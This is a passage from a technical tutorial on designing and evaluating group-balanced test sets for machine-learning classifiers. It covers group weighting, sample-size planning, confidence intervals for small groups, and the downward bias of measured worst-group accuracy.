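The plain average on a balanced test set describes a population that probably doesn't exist. Suppose someone retrains the invented classifier so that it gets 65% of waterbirds on land right instead of 60%, with the other three accuracies unchanged. On the official Waterbirds test set, its plain average is

(2,255 × 99% + 2,255 × 80% + 642 × 65% + 642 × 95%) / 5,794 = 87.4%.

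The adjusted average uses the shares from the training set instead:

0.730 × 99% + 0.038 × 80% + 0.012 × 65% + 0.220 × 95% = 97.0%.

Most of the gap comes from landbirds on water, which make up 39% of the test set but less than 4% of the training set. Both averages are poor at detecting the effect of the retraining, which raised worst-group accuracy by five points but the plain average by only about half a point and the adjusted average by 0.06 points.

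On CelebA, the two averages nearly agree because the group proportions in the official test set are close to those in the training set. A model with group accuracies of 95%, 99%, 90% and 45%, in the order of the table, has a plain average of 95.4% and an adjusted average of 95.5%.

The weights need to be checked as carefully as the accuracies. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) appears to swap both the birds and the backgrounds when it lists the Waterbirds training shares. It gives 72.7% as the share of waterbirds on water, but that is the share of landbirds on land. With those weights, the retrained classifier's weighted average would be 94.5% instead of 97.0%. The term "average accuracy" can also mislead, because *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses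 it for an average weighted by training shares.

If the builder knows the mix of groups the model will be used on, weighting by that mix gives a more relevant average than weighting by training shares. Training shares are clearly inadequate when a group is missing from the training data. Le and colleagues tested skin-cancer classifiers on 821 malignant lesions photographed with a patch, a group with no training images. This group has zero weight in the adjusted average, so a model could misclassify all 821 lesions without changing that average.

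### What a rare group costs to collect

If a group makes up a share s of the source, a random sample of N examples contains N × s of its members on average. Collecting n members therefore takes about

N = n / s

random examples. Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA, so 1,000 of them would take 1,000 / 0.009, or about 111,000 images. Because the number found varies by chance, a sample of that size would fall short about half the time. A builder who wants to be 95% sure of reaching 1,000 should plan for about 5% more.

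Someone has to label all of those images for hair colour and gender, and about 110,000 of them belong to other groups. Filling the test set can also leave too few images of the rare group for training and validation. Putting 1,000 of CelebA's 1,749 images of blond men in the test set would leave 749 for both.

A classifier can reduce the number of images people have to label by searching for likely group members first. Suppose it flags 3% of images and catches 80% of the blond men. The builder then needs a pool of about 139,000 images, but people have to check only the 4,200 or so that the classifier flags. This biases the test set, because the blond men the classifier misses are probably harder to recognize. If the model under test classifies 70% of the caught ones and 30% of the missed ones correctly, its true accuracy on the group is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, but the accuracy measured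 on the test set will be 70%.

To correct for this, the builder can label a random sample of the images that the classifier did not flag and give the blond men found there a larger weight. In this example, only about one unflagged image in 540 shows a blond man, so the sample will contain few of them, but the builder may still learn from it whether the search is missing a particular kind of image. Using a search classifier unrelated to the models under test also helps, since otherwise the search may leave out the images those models get wrong.

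### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Suppose instead that the total number of test examples is fixed and the builder can fill every group, for example by pasting or generating images. The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because the test sample is limited. For a group with true accuracy p and n independent test examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

To give all the groups the same standard error, p(1 − p)/n has to be the same for every group, so n must be proportional to p(1 − p). With N examples in total,

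n(g) = N × p(g)(1 − p(g)) / (the sum of p(1 − p) over all groups).

Groups with accuracy near 50% get the most examples. For a fixed total, this division minimizes the largest standard error among the groups.

The best division for the *average* is different. Let w(g) be the weight of group g in the average. The squared standard error of the average is then the sum over groups of

w(g)² p(g)(1 − p(g)) / n(g).

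Adding one example to a group lowers its term by roughly w² p(1 − p)/n². If that reduction is larger for one group than for another, moving an example from the second to the first improves the average. At the best division, the reduction is therefore the same for every group, and taking square roots gives

n(g) proportional to w(g) × √(p(g)(1 − p(g))).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. It gives a rare group few examples because the group has little weight in the average.

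The table applies these rules to a total of 5,794 images and the original version of the invented classifier, which is 60% accurate on waterbirds on land. The last two columns are standard errors in percentage points.

| Mix | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Error for waterbirds on land | Error for adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
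| Natural proportions | 4,227 | 222 | 68 | 1,277 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,968 | 628 | 234 | 1,964 | 3.2 | 0.19 |
| Attribute balanced within each label | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| All groups equal | about 1,449 | about 1,449 | about 1,449 | about 1,449 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Equal standard errors | 125 | 2,027 | 3,040 | 602 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Equal groups look very good here because they reduce the error of the worst-group accuracy estimate from 5.9 points under natural proportions to 1.3, while barely raising the error of the adjusted average. The classifier almost never fails on landbirds on land, so about 1,450 of them are enough to show this. Neyman allocation lowers the error of the average by a few hundredths of a point relative to equal groups but more than doubles the error of the worst-group estimate, so it is a poor choice for a test set meant mainly to measure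 worst-group accuracy.

The mix with equal standard errors measures waterbirds on land best, but it requires knowing the accuracies in advance, and they differ between models. If a later model gets only 85% of landbirds on land, the standard error for that group's 125 images will be 3.2 points. This can easily happen, because methods that favour the rare groups sometimes lower accuracy on the common ones. A builder with no idea of the accuracies can assume 50% for every group, the value at which p(1 − p) is largest, and the rule then gives groups of equal size.

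### Labelling in two rounds

A builder who can add examples later doesn't have to guess each group's accuracy in advance. They can first test the model on a modest, equal number of examples from every group, then use the remaining budget to add examples from the groups where accuracy looks lowest.

Suppose the budget is 1,600 images and the first round uses 200 from each of the four Waterbirds groups. If the invented classifier scores close to its true accuracies, the estimate for waterbirds on land is 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Landbirds on water come next at 80%, too far above to plausibly be the worst group, so the builder can spend all 800 remaining images on waterbirds on land. The estimate from those 800 images alone has a standard error of 1.7 points. Dividing the whole budget equally would have given 400 images per group and a standard error of 2.4 points for waterbirds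 on land.

The choice is harder when two groups have similar accuracies. If the true accuracies are 60% and 65%, with 200 images from each group, the better group will score lower about 15% of the time. The second round should therefore include every group that scores within about 10 points of the lowest, which is two standard errors of the difference at this sample size.

The final accuracy for each group in the second round should come from the new images only, not from both rounds pooled, because the first-round results determined which groups got more images. A group that scored too high by chance in the first round gets no new images, so its score stays too high, while a group that scored too low gets new images that correct its score. With 800 new images, leaving out the first 200 loses very little precision.

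A test set meant for several models needs a first round of testing on several models, preferably trained in different ways. The builder then adds images to any group where at least one model's accuracy is near its lowest. Otherwise the set will measure worst-group accuracy precisely only for the first model.

### Pasted and generated images

Most of the newer benchmarks with many groups make their images because this avoids the expense of collecting them. The table compares some of these benchmarks with Waterbirds.

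| Test set | How its makers produced the images | Groups | Test images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Real birds pasted onto real backgrounds | 4 | 642 or 2,255 |
| UrbanCars | Cars and a second object pasted onto backgrounds | 8 | 125, if divided equally |
| SpuCoSun | Generated objects in real scenes | 16 | about 251 |
| SpuCoAnimals | Photographs selected from ImageNet | 8 | 500 |

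The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the spurious attributes are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the second object matches the label with probability 0.95, independently of the background. If the background matches equally often, neither matches the label in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the training images, or about 20 out of 7,989. A random test set of 1,000 images would contain two or three such images. Choosing which background and second object to paste into each image fixes this shortage, but the 1,000 images still have to cover eight groups.

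Groups of 125 images are large enough to detect big differences between models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. Three models with similar accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday images, had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Sampling error can't explain the 55-point gap between the lowest and highest. But at 80% accuracy, the standard error on 125 images is 3.6 points, so the set can't reliably rank models a few points apart.

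Joshi and colleagues made both SpuCo datasets. SpuCoSun reverses the usual roles of object and scene. The label is the type of scene, and the spurious attribute is an object produced by an image generator, such as a golf ball in a recreational scene. Each minority group makes up only 0.5% of its class in training, but all 16 groups are the same size in the test set.

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated whole images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They filled in a text template with the breed, background, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave it to an image generator. A second model captioned each image, and they kept only images whose captions contained the important keywords, such as "dog". They made 3,168 images for each combination of breed and background, and 152,064 in all.

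The Spawrious test sets contain none of the pairings of breed and background that are common in training. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in another are in a desert, with the rest on a beach, while every test bulldog is on dirt, the usual training background for Labradors. Because the shortcut fails on every test image, the test alone can't measure how much accuracy the model loses relative to the familiar pairings. Lynch and colleagues had to measure accuracy on those pairings separately (98% to 99%). They also chose the easy, medium and hard versions by how well ERM did on them, which somewhat biases comparisons on the hard versions against ERM.

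Checking that a generated image's caption mentions a dog doesn't confirm the breed, and this filter may remove images in which the dog is hard to see, which makes the test easier. The generator may also bring unintended correlations between breeds, poses and places into the test set because it learned them in training.

Pasting has a different weakness, which is that the animal's pose doesn't change to suit the new background. A duck photographed on a lake may have its legs hidden by the water, so it has no visible legs when pasted into a bamboo forest, whereas real ducks on land stand and walk. Keeping the pose fixed helps isolate the effect of the background, and *Inference Dynamics* goes further with UrbanCars by replacing only the background layer and leaving the car and the other object exactly as they were. But accuracy on pasted ducks may be a poor guide to accuracy on real ones, and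 two kinds of forest are a narrow sample of land. Differences of this kind may partly explain the finding in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another.

Natural photographs avoid these problems if the builder can find enough of them. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and found 13 pairs of objects with at least 100 test images of every kind: both objects, each one alone, and neither. For each pair, the researchers controlled the correlation without altering any image, by sampling training sets of 2,000 images with correlations ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The requirement of 100 images excludes pairs of objects that almost never appear apart, which have the strongest natural correlations.

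Anyone relying on pasted or generated images can at least collect a small set of real photographs from the worst group and score it separately. For Waterbirds, a few hundred photographs of ducks and gulls on land would be enough. If a model's accuracy on these photographs is far from its accuracy on the pasted images, the pasted score is a poor predictor of how the model will do outside the benchmark.

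## How many examples each group needs

Accuracy measured on a small group is uncertain, and the builder can calculate how uncertain before collecting any examples. The last section used the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), to divide a budget between groups. The same formula gives the number of examples each group needs.

### From standard error to sample size

Each test example scores 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's true accuracy on the group is p, the average score is p. Squaring a 1 or a 0 doesn't change it, so the average squared score is also p. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is p − p², or p(1 − p).

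The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of correct answers among n examples has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of this. The formula assumes that getting one example right doesn't change the probability of getting another right, which may not hold for several photographs of the same person.

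In a reasonably large group, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. Calling that distance the margin m and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| True accuracy | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 | 3,458 |
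| 95% | 73 | 203 | 457 | 1,825 |

Each count is for one group, not the whole test set. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, so most rare groups don't have enough to meet the counts in the last column.

The accuracy to plan for is the lowest that a tested model might plausibly have on the group. A builder who expects 90% and collects 139 examples will get a margin of 8.1 points instead of 5 if the model is only 60% accurate. If the builder has no idea what the accuracy will be, the 50% row is the safe choice.

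### Where the simple interval fails

The usual 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error formula uses the measured accuracy in place of p. The interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples, and the share of samples in which it actually does is its *coverage*.

The interval fails most clearly when the model makes no errors on a group. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even if the group has only ten examples. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all ten right about 60% of the time, and each time the interval excludes the true accuracy. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated groups of 10 to 250 examples and found that at high accuracies and sizes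 below 50, coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or lower.

Larger groups improve the simple interval's coverage less than one might expect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100% and simulated test results for each. With 100 examples, the interval contained the true accuracy in 92.5% of simulations.

Coverage can also jump when the true accuracy changes only slightly. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 examples, exact coverage is 95.2% for a true accuracy of 89.4% but only 91.1% for 89.3%. This happens because 100 examples can produce only 101 different scores. A score of 94 correct, which comes up about 4% of the time, gives an interval that starts at 89.35%, so it includes 89.4% but not 89.3%.

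The same thing can happen in a group of several hundred. For a model that is right 99.5% of the time, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 examples, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592 examples, the interval from a test with exactly one error just misses 99.5%, and about 15% of tests have exactly one error.

Many textbooks say the simple interval is safe if the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers are both at least 5 or 10. With 40 examples and an accuracy of 50%, both expected counts are 20, but Brown and colleagues report that the interval's coverage is 91.9%.

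The basic bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width when the model makes no errors. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the accuracy varies between them. If the observed results contain no errors, neither does any new sample, so the accuracy never varies. Anglin fixes this by adding one invented correct answer and one invented wrong answer before resampling.

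### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson

The Wilson interval avoids putting the measured accuracy into the standard error. It contains every candidate accuracy p that is within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors of the measured accuracy a:

|a − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. Writing z for 1.96, they are

[a + z²/(2n) ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

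Since z² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the accuracy after adding two correct and two wrong answers to the data. This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly in a small group and hardly at all in a large one.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true accuracy at which a score at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

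Suppose a group has 30 examples and a model gets 27 right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 points, so the simple 95% interval is 90% ± 10.7 points, which extends past 100%. For the Wilson interval, z²/n is 0.128, so the centre is (0.9 + 0.064)/1.128 = 85.5% and the half-width is 11.1 points.

If the model gets all 30 examples right, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 88.4%. A model with true accuracy p gets a perfect score with probability p³⁰, and the lower end is the value of p that makes this probability 0.025.

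| Result | Simple | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 correct | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% | 73.5% to 97.9% |
| 30 of 30 correct | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

A model that gets all 30 of a group's test examples right could still have an error rate above 10% on that group. With no errors, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for accuracy passes 95% at 72 examples and 99% at 368.

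The choice between the two depends mostly on how to treat small shortfalls in coverage. Clopper-Pearson never covers less than 95%, but it is wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval. For groups of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys, which is a different Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ranked methods by the width of the interval plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and Wilson and Jeffreys ranked best on simulated right-or-wrong data.

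The Wilson interval is a good default for reporting a group's accuracy. Clopper-Pearson is better when someone will act on the claim that the accuracy is above some level, because its guaranteed coverage then justifies a slightly wider interval. Python's SciPy library computes both from the number correct and the group size, so they are about as easy to use as the simple interval.

For large groups, the simple and Wilson intervals are nearly the same. In Anglin's example of 264 correct out of 300, the simple interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. The table of sample sizes above is also safe for planning, except in its bottom left corner. For a margin of 5 points, Anglin's own table, which uses a simplified version of Wilson, gives 245 examples at 80% accuracy, 145 at 90% and 93 at 95%. The simple formula gives 246, 139 and 73.

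### When the Hoeffding bound is worth its price

Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that if n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by m or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nm²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives ln(40)/(2m²), which is 738 examples for a margin of 5 points. A margin of 3 points takes 2,050 examples and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445.

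The true accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so the builder doesn't have to guess it. But because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of scores, it requires nearly twice as many examples as the simple formula at 50% accuracy and more than five times as many at 90%.

For plain accuracy, the extra examples are rarely worth collecting. The Clopper-Pearson interval is also valid at every accuracy and group size, and about 400 examples keep its margin within 5 points even when accuracy is 50%.

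Hoeffding's bound is more useful when the scores are fractions, because Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals require each score to be 0 or 1. In CivilComments, an evaluator might give the model 0.7 for a comment if 70% of the crowdworkers who judged it agreed with the model's answer. A builder who needs a firm guarantee on such scores, perhaps for a contract or a regulator, has a reason to collect the extra examples that Hoeffding's bound requires. The bound still assumes independent examples, and it doesn't account for wrong labels or bias in how the group was collected.

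### How precise the benchmarks are

The table gives the 95% margin, in percentage points, for the smallest test group in several benchmarks at three possible accuracies. *SAGE* lists the group sizes for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. The training images show cats on beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, while all the test images show animals on shelves.

| Benchmark and smallest group | Test examples | At 60% | At 70% | At 90% |
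|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, entailments with negation | 886 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on either background | 642 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments mentioning other religions | 520 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| MetaShift, cats on shelves | 201 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 180 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

These margins are small enough to support the finding that made worst-group accuracy popular. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with ERM, with a margin of about 7 points, and 88.3% with group DRO and early stopping. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a 47-point gap.

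These confidence intervals are too wide for many of the comparisons people have since made with the benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues also tried group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights instead of early stopping, and it reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. All the CelebA worst-group scores mentioned here match whole numbers of correct answers out of 180, so blond men were almost certainly the worst group each time. The two group DRO scores correspond to 156 and 159 correct answers, and the Wilson interval for the higher one runs from 82.8% to 92.2%.

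If accuracy on blond men is 90%, estimating it with a margin of error of 2 points would take 865 images of blond men, about half of those in CelebA. A margin of 1 point would take 3,458, almost twice as many as the dataset contains.

The figure in brackets after a published score often shows how much the score varies when the model is retrained, rather than the sampling error from the test set. Koh and colleagues trained each CivilComments model with five random seeds because scores on the small groups varied a lot between runs. Their best method had a worst-group accuracy of 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the seeds. All five models were scored on the same test comments, so if the 520 comments in the smallest group happen to be unusually hard, they lower all five scores and averaging doesn't help. A reader who wants to know how the method would do on new comments has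 to allow for both kinds of variation.

### Minimum sizes in practice

Koh and colleagues set a minimum of 500 comments per group for CivilComments, which keeps the margin of error at or below 4.4 points whatever the accuracy. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) requires only 100 examples for each combination of identity and label in the same dataset. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) also uses a minimum of 100 when measuring accuracy on combinations of attributes such as race and age.

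*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for checking medical imaging models group by group, lets the user choose the minimum group size. It uses a separate threshold of 50 examples to select the confidence interval for AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At or below 50, it switches to another interval because the usual one misses the true value far too often in small groups.

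The table shows what these sizes buy, using half the width of the Wilson interval.

| Group size | At 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 points | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 7.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 13.4 points | 10.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 30 | 16.8 points | 13.9 points | 11.1 points |

A hundred examples from a group are enough to reveal a serious failure. If a model gets 95% on most groups and 60% on one, the confidence interval for the weak group is roughly 50% to 69%, well below 95%. Even 50 examples would be enough in this case. But neither size is enough to show that a new method gains 3 points, and 500 examples are barely enough to measure one model's accuracy to within 3 points.

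Hospitals and other sources of real data often can't provide 500 examples per group. *KAISEN* (2026) tested clinical risk models on 78 patient groups. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Requiring 500 would have removed more than two thirds of the groups, including the smallest, which people most concerned about unequal care might want to see.

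Even a deliberately balanced test set can have small groups. For one of their case studies, Sutariya and Petersen built a set of 1,757 chest X-rays by sampling 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups. If a model detects 80% of the cases of one disease in one racial group, the margin of error with 35 cases is about 13 percentage points. They focused instead on how often the model wrongly reported "no finding" for a patient who had one. This measure pools patients with any disease, so it uses around 300 X-rays per racial group, and it showed a significant gap between groups.

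Dropping groups below a size cut-off can only raise worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, and small groups are often the ones where models do badly. Suppose a builder drops a group of 60 examples, of which a model gets 30 right, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 80%. The Wilson interval for the dropped group is 38% to 62%, which is wide but far below 80%. It is better to report every group's accuracy with its size and interval, and to use a cut-off only to decide which groups can support a precise claim.

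### Starting from the decision

If someone will use the test to make a decision, that decision determines how many examples each group needs. A margin of error of 3 or 5 points is often an arbitrary target.

Suppose a company will deploy a classifier only if its accuracy on a particular group is above 85%. Measuring 87% isn't enough, since a model with a true accuracy of 84% could easily score that by luck. The usual remedy is to approve the model only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above 85%.

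A medical trial illustrates the difference. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The software detected 173 of the 198 participants who had more than a mild form of the disease. Its estimated sensitivity, or accuracy on that group, was 87.2%, with an interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded the trial's preset endpoint of 85%. The estimate was above 85%, but the data are also compatible with a true sensitivity of 82%. The results did rule out the lower values that the trial had specified as inferior.

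To choose n for the company's test, someone has to settle three things:

1. The acceptable chance of approving a model whose true accuracy is only 85%. Take 5%.
2. A true accuracy that the company would be sorry to reject. Take 90%.
3. The chance of approving a model that good, which is called the *power* of the test. Take 80%.

Let p₀ be the threshold and p₁ the accuracy in the second item. The score needed for approval has to be 1.645 standard errors above p₀, so that a model at the threshold reaches it only 5% of the time. It also has to be 0.842 standard errors below p₁, so that a model at p₁ reaches it 80% of the time. The two distances together must fill the gap between p₀ and p₁, which gives

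n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

With 85% and 90%, the top of the fraction is 0.587 + 0.253 = 0.840 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is 283.

The passing score comes from exact binomial probabilities. A model with a true accuracy of 85% gets at least 251 of the 283 examples right about 4.5% of the time, and at least 250 right about 6.5% of the time, so 251 (88.7%) is the lowest passing score that keeps its chance of passing below 5%. Requiring this score is the same as requiring the lower end of a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval to be above 85%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% passes about 80% of the time, as planned.

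A model with true accuracy of 87% also meets the company's requirement, but it would pass only about 23% of the time. The number of examples needed for 80% power rises steeply as true accuracy approaches the threshold.

| True accuracy of the model | Examples needed to show it is above 85% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60 |
| 92% | 136 |
| 90% | 283 |
| 88% | 824 |
| 87% | 1,894 |

If the group's size is fixed, the same calculation shows whether the test is worth running. With CelebA's 180 blond men, a model needs 162 correct answers, exactly 90%, to show that its accuracy is above 85%. A model whose true accuracy is 90% would get that many right only about 56% of the time. With a Waterbirds group of 642, the same model would pass the test about 99% of the time.

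Lowering the acceptable chance of a wrong approval from 5% to 2.5% changes 1.645 to 1.96 in the formula and raises n from 283 to 363. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* used the 2.5% standard in a later trial of retinal software. The software's measured sensitivity was 79.6%, and the paper compared the one-sided 97.5% lower bound of 75.1% with an endpoint registered in advance.

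The number of examples and the passing score have to stay fixed once testing starts. If the company keeps adding examples until the model passes, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 85% has another chance to pass by luck at each check, and the risk of a wrong approval rises well above 5%. The calculation also applies only to a group chosen before anyone sees the results. A group picked because it scored lowest needs different treatment, since the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below that group's true accuracy.

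## Estimating the lowest accuracy across several groups

A group can score lowest partly because its test examples happened to be hard. Measured worst-group accuracy is therefore too low on average, and an ordinary confidence interval around it can miss the true value too often.

### Why the minimum is too low on average

Let A(g) be the model's true accuracy on group g and Â(g) its measured accuracy. Over many repeated test sets, Â(g) averages out to A(g). On each test set, the lowest measured accuracy is at most Â(g), whichever group g is. Averaging over the test sets then gives

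average of min Â ≤ A(g)

for every group, including the one that is truly worst. The average measured minimum is therefore at most the true minimum.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a concave function, such as the minimum, is never more than the function's value at the averages. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) apply the same inequality to the opposite problem, the "winner's curse", in which a company that tests several versions of a product and picks the best-scoring one usually overestimates how good it is.

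With two groups, the source of the bias is easy to see. The lower of two scores a and b is

(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

The lower of two measured accuracies equals their mean minus half the distance between them. The mean is correct on average, but noise creates some distance even when the model is equally accurate on both groups, so the lower score tends to underestimate worst-group accuracy.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of four groups, with 180 test examples per group. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.24 percentage points. The lowest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.03, so the lowest of the four measured accuracies averages about 87.7%, which is 1.03 × 2.24 = 2.3 points below the model's true accuracy on every group.

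| Equally good groups | Average lowest draw | Shortfall with 180 examples per group | Shortfall with 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | −1.03 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 16 | −1.77 | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 64 | −2.34 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |

Dividing the same examples more finely is worse still, because the groups also shrink. Splitting those 720 examples into 16 groups of 45 raises the shortfall from 2.3 points to about 8. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show the effect on real predictions by comparing 33 language-model prompts against a starting prompt on MultiNLI. When they split the same test examples into ten random groups, the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to none, although the predictions were unchanged. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), whose number of groups grows with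 the square of the number of classes, also tries the average accuracy on the three worst groups, which depends less on a single unlucky group.

The bias can also be mistaken for a flaw in a method. Octadion and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four groups. The share of prediction sets containing the true label averaged 90.2% across the groups, but the lowest group's share was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the average. They conclude that a procedure working exactly as intended would have produced a shortfall of about that size.

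The bias shrinks when one group is clearly worst, because the same group then scores lowest almost every time. If one of the four groups of 180 stays at 90% and the others rise to 92%, the bias drops from 2.3 points to about 0.9. With the others at 95%, it is about 0.1. For the invented classifier on the official Waterbirds test set, the two lowest groups are 20 points apart, more than nine standard errors of the difference, so the bias is practically zero.

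Measured worst-group accuracy falls furthest below the true value for models trained to do equally well on all groups. For a model with 90% accuracy on all four Waterbirds groups, it would be 0.7 to 1.2 points too low. Comparing ERM, which usually has one very weak group, with a method such as group DRO therefore slightly understates the improvement.

### The same bias in measures of disparity

Noise also makes the differences between groups look larger than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of disparity in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and the variance across groups. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with true accuracies evenly spaced from a chosen lower limit to 90%, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure overestimated the disparity on average.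 With equal-sized groups, the bias grew with the number of groups, so a model could appear less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true disparities were the same.

For the variance, the bias has a simple formula:

expected variance of the measured accuracies = variance of the true accuracies + average squared standard error.

An evaluator can correct the estimate by estimating the standard errors and subtracting the last term, but an ordinary bootstrap interval around the corrected estimate is still badly wrong. Lum and colleagues checked this with 100 groups, which had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The true accuracy was either 80% for every group or spread from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

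| Groups | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The double correction subtracts the variance due to both the original sampling and the bootstrap from each resample, because a single correction would leave in the noise that the bootstrap adds. For a group of 50 with 80% accuracy, the squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies of identical groups would vary with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Resampling the 50 results adds almost the same variance again.

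The second correction changed the conclusion in a real example. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult Income dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without correction, the intervals for the variance in the true positive rate (the share of high earners the model identified) excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data can't rule out that the model works equally well for everyone, though they don't show that it does.

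The correction for the variance across groups can't be applied to the minimum. The bias of the variance depends only on the standard errors, but the bias of the minimum also depends on the unknown gaps between the true accuracies. Adding 2.3 points to the lowest of four scores would correct the bias if all four true accuracies were equal, but it would overestimate the lowest accuracy if one group were clearly worst.

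The bootstrap doesn't fully correct this bias either. In the four-group example, the measured minimum is 2.3 points too low on average, and the minimum of a bootstrap resample is 3.3 points too low because resampling adds noise to that already in the test set. The usual correction estimates the bias as the difference between them, 1.0 point, which leaves 1.3 points uncorrected. Berman and colleagues review modified bootstraps that work in very large samples even when groups are tied, but in their simulations the results depended heavily on tuning parameters.

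### Lower bounds that need no correction

People who deploy a model mostly want to know how low its accuracy could be on any group. They can get this from a lower bound without estimating the bias.

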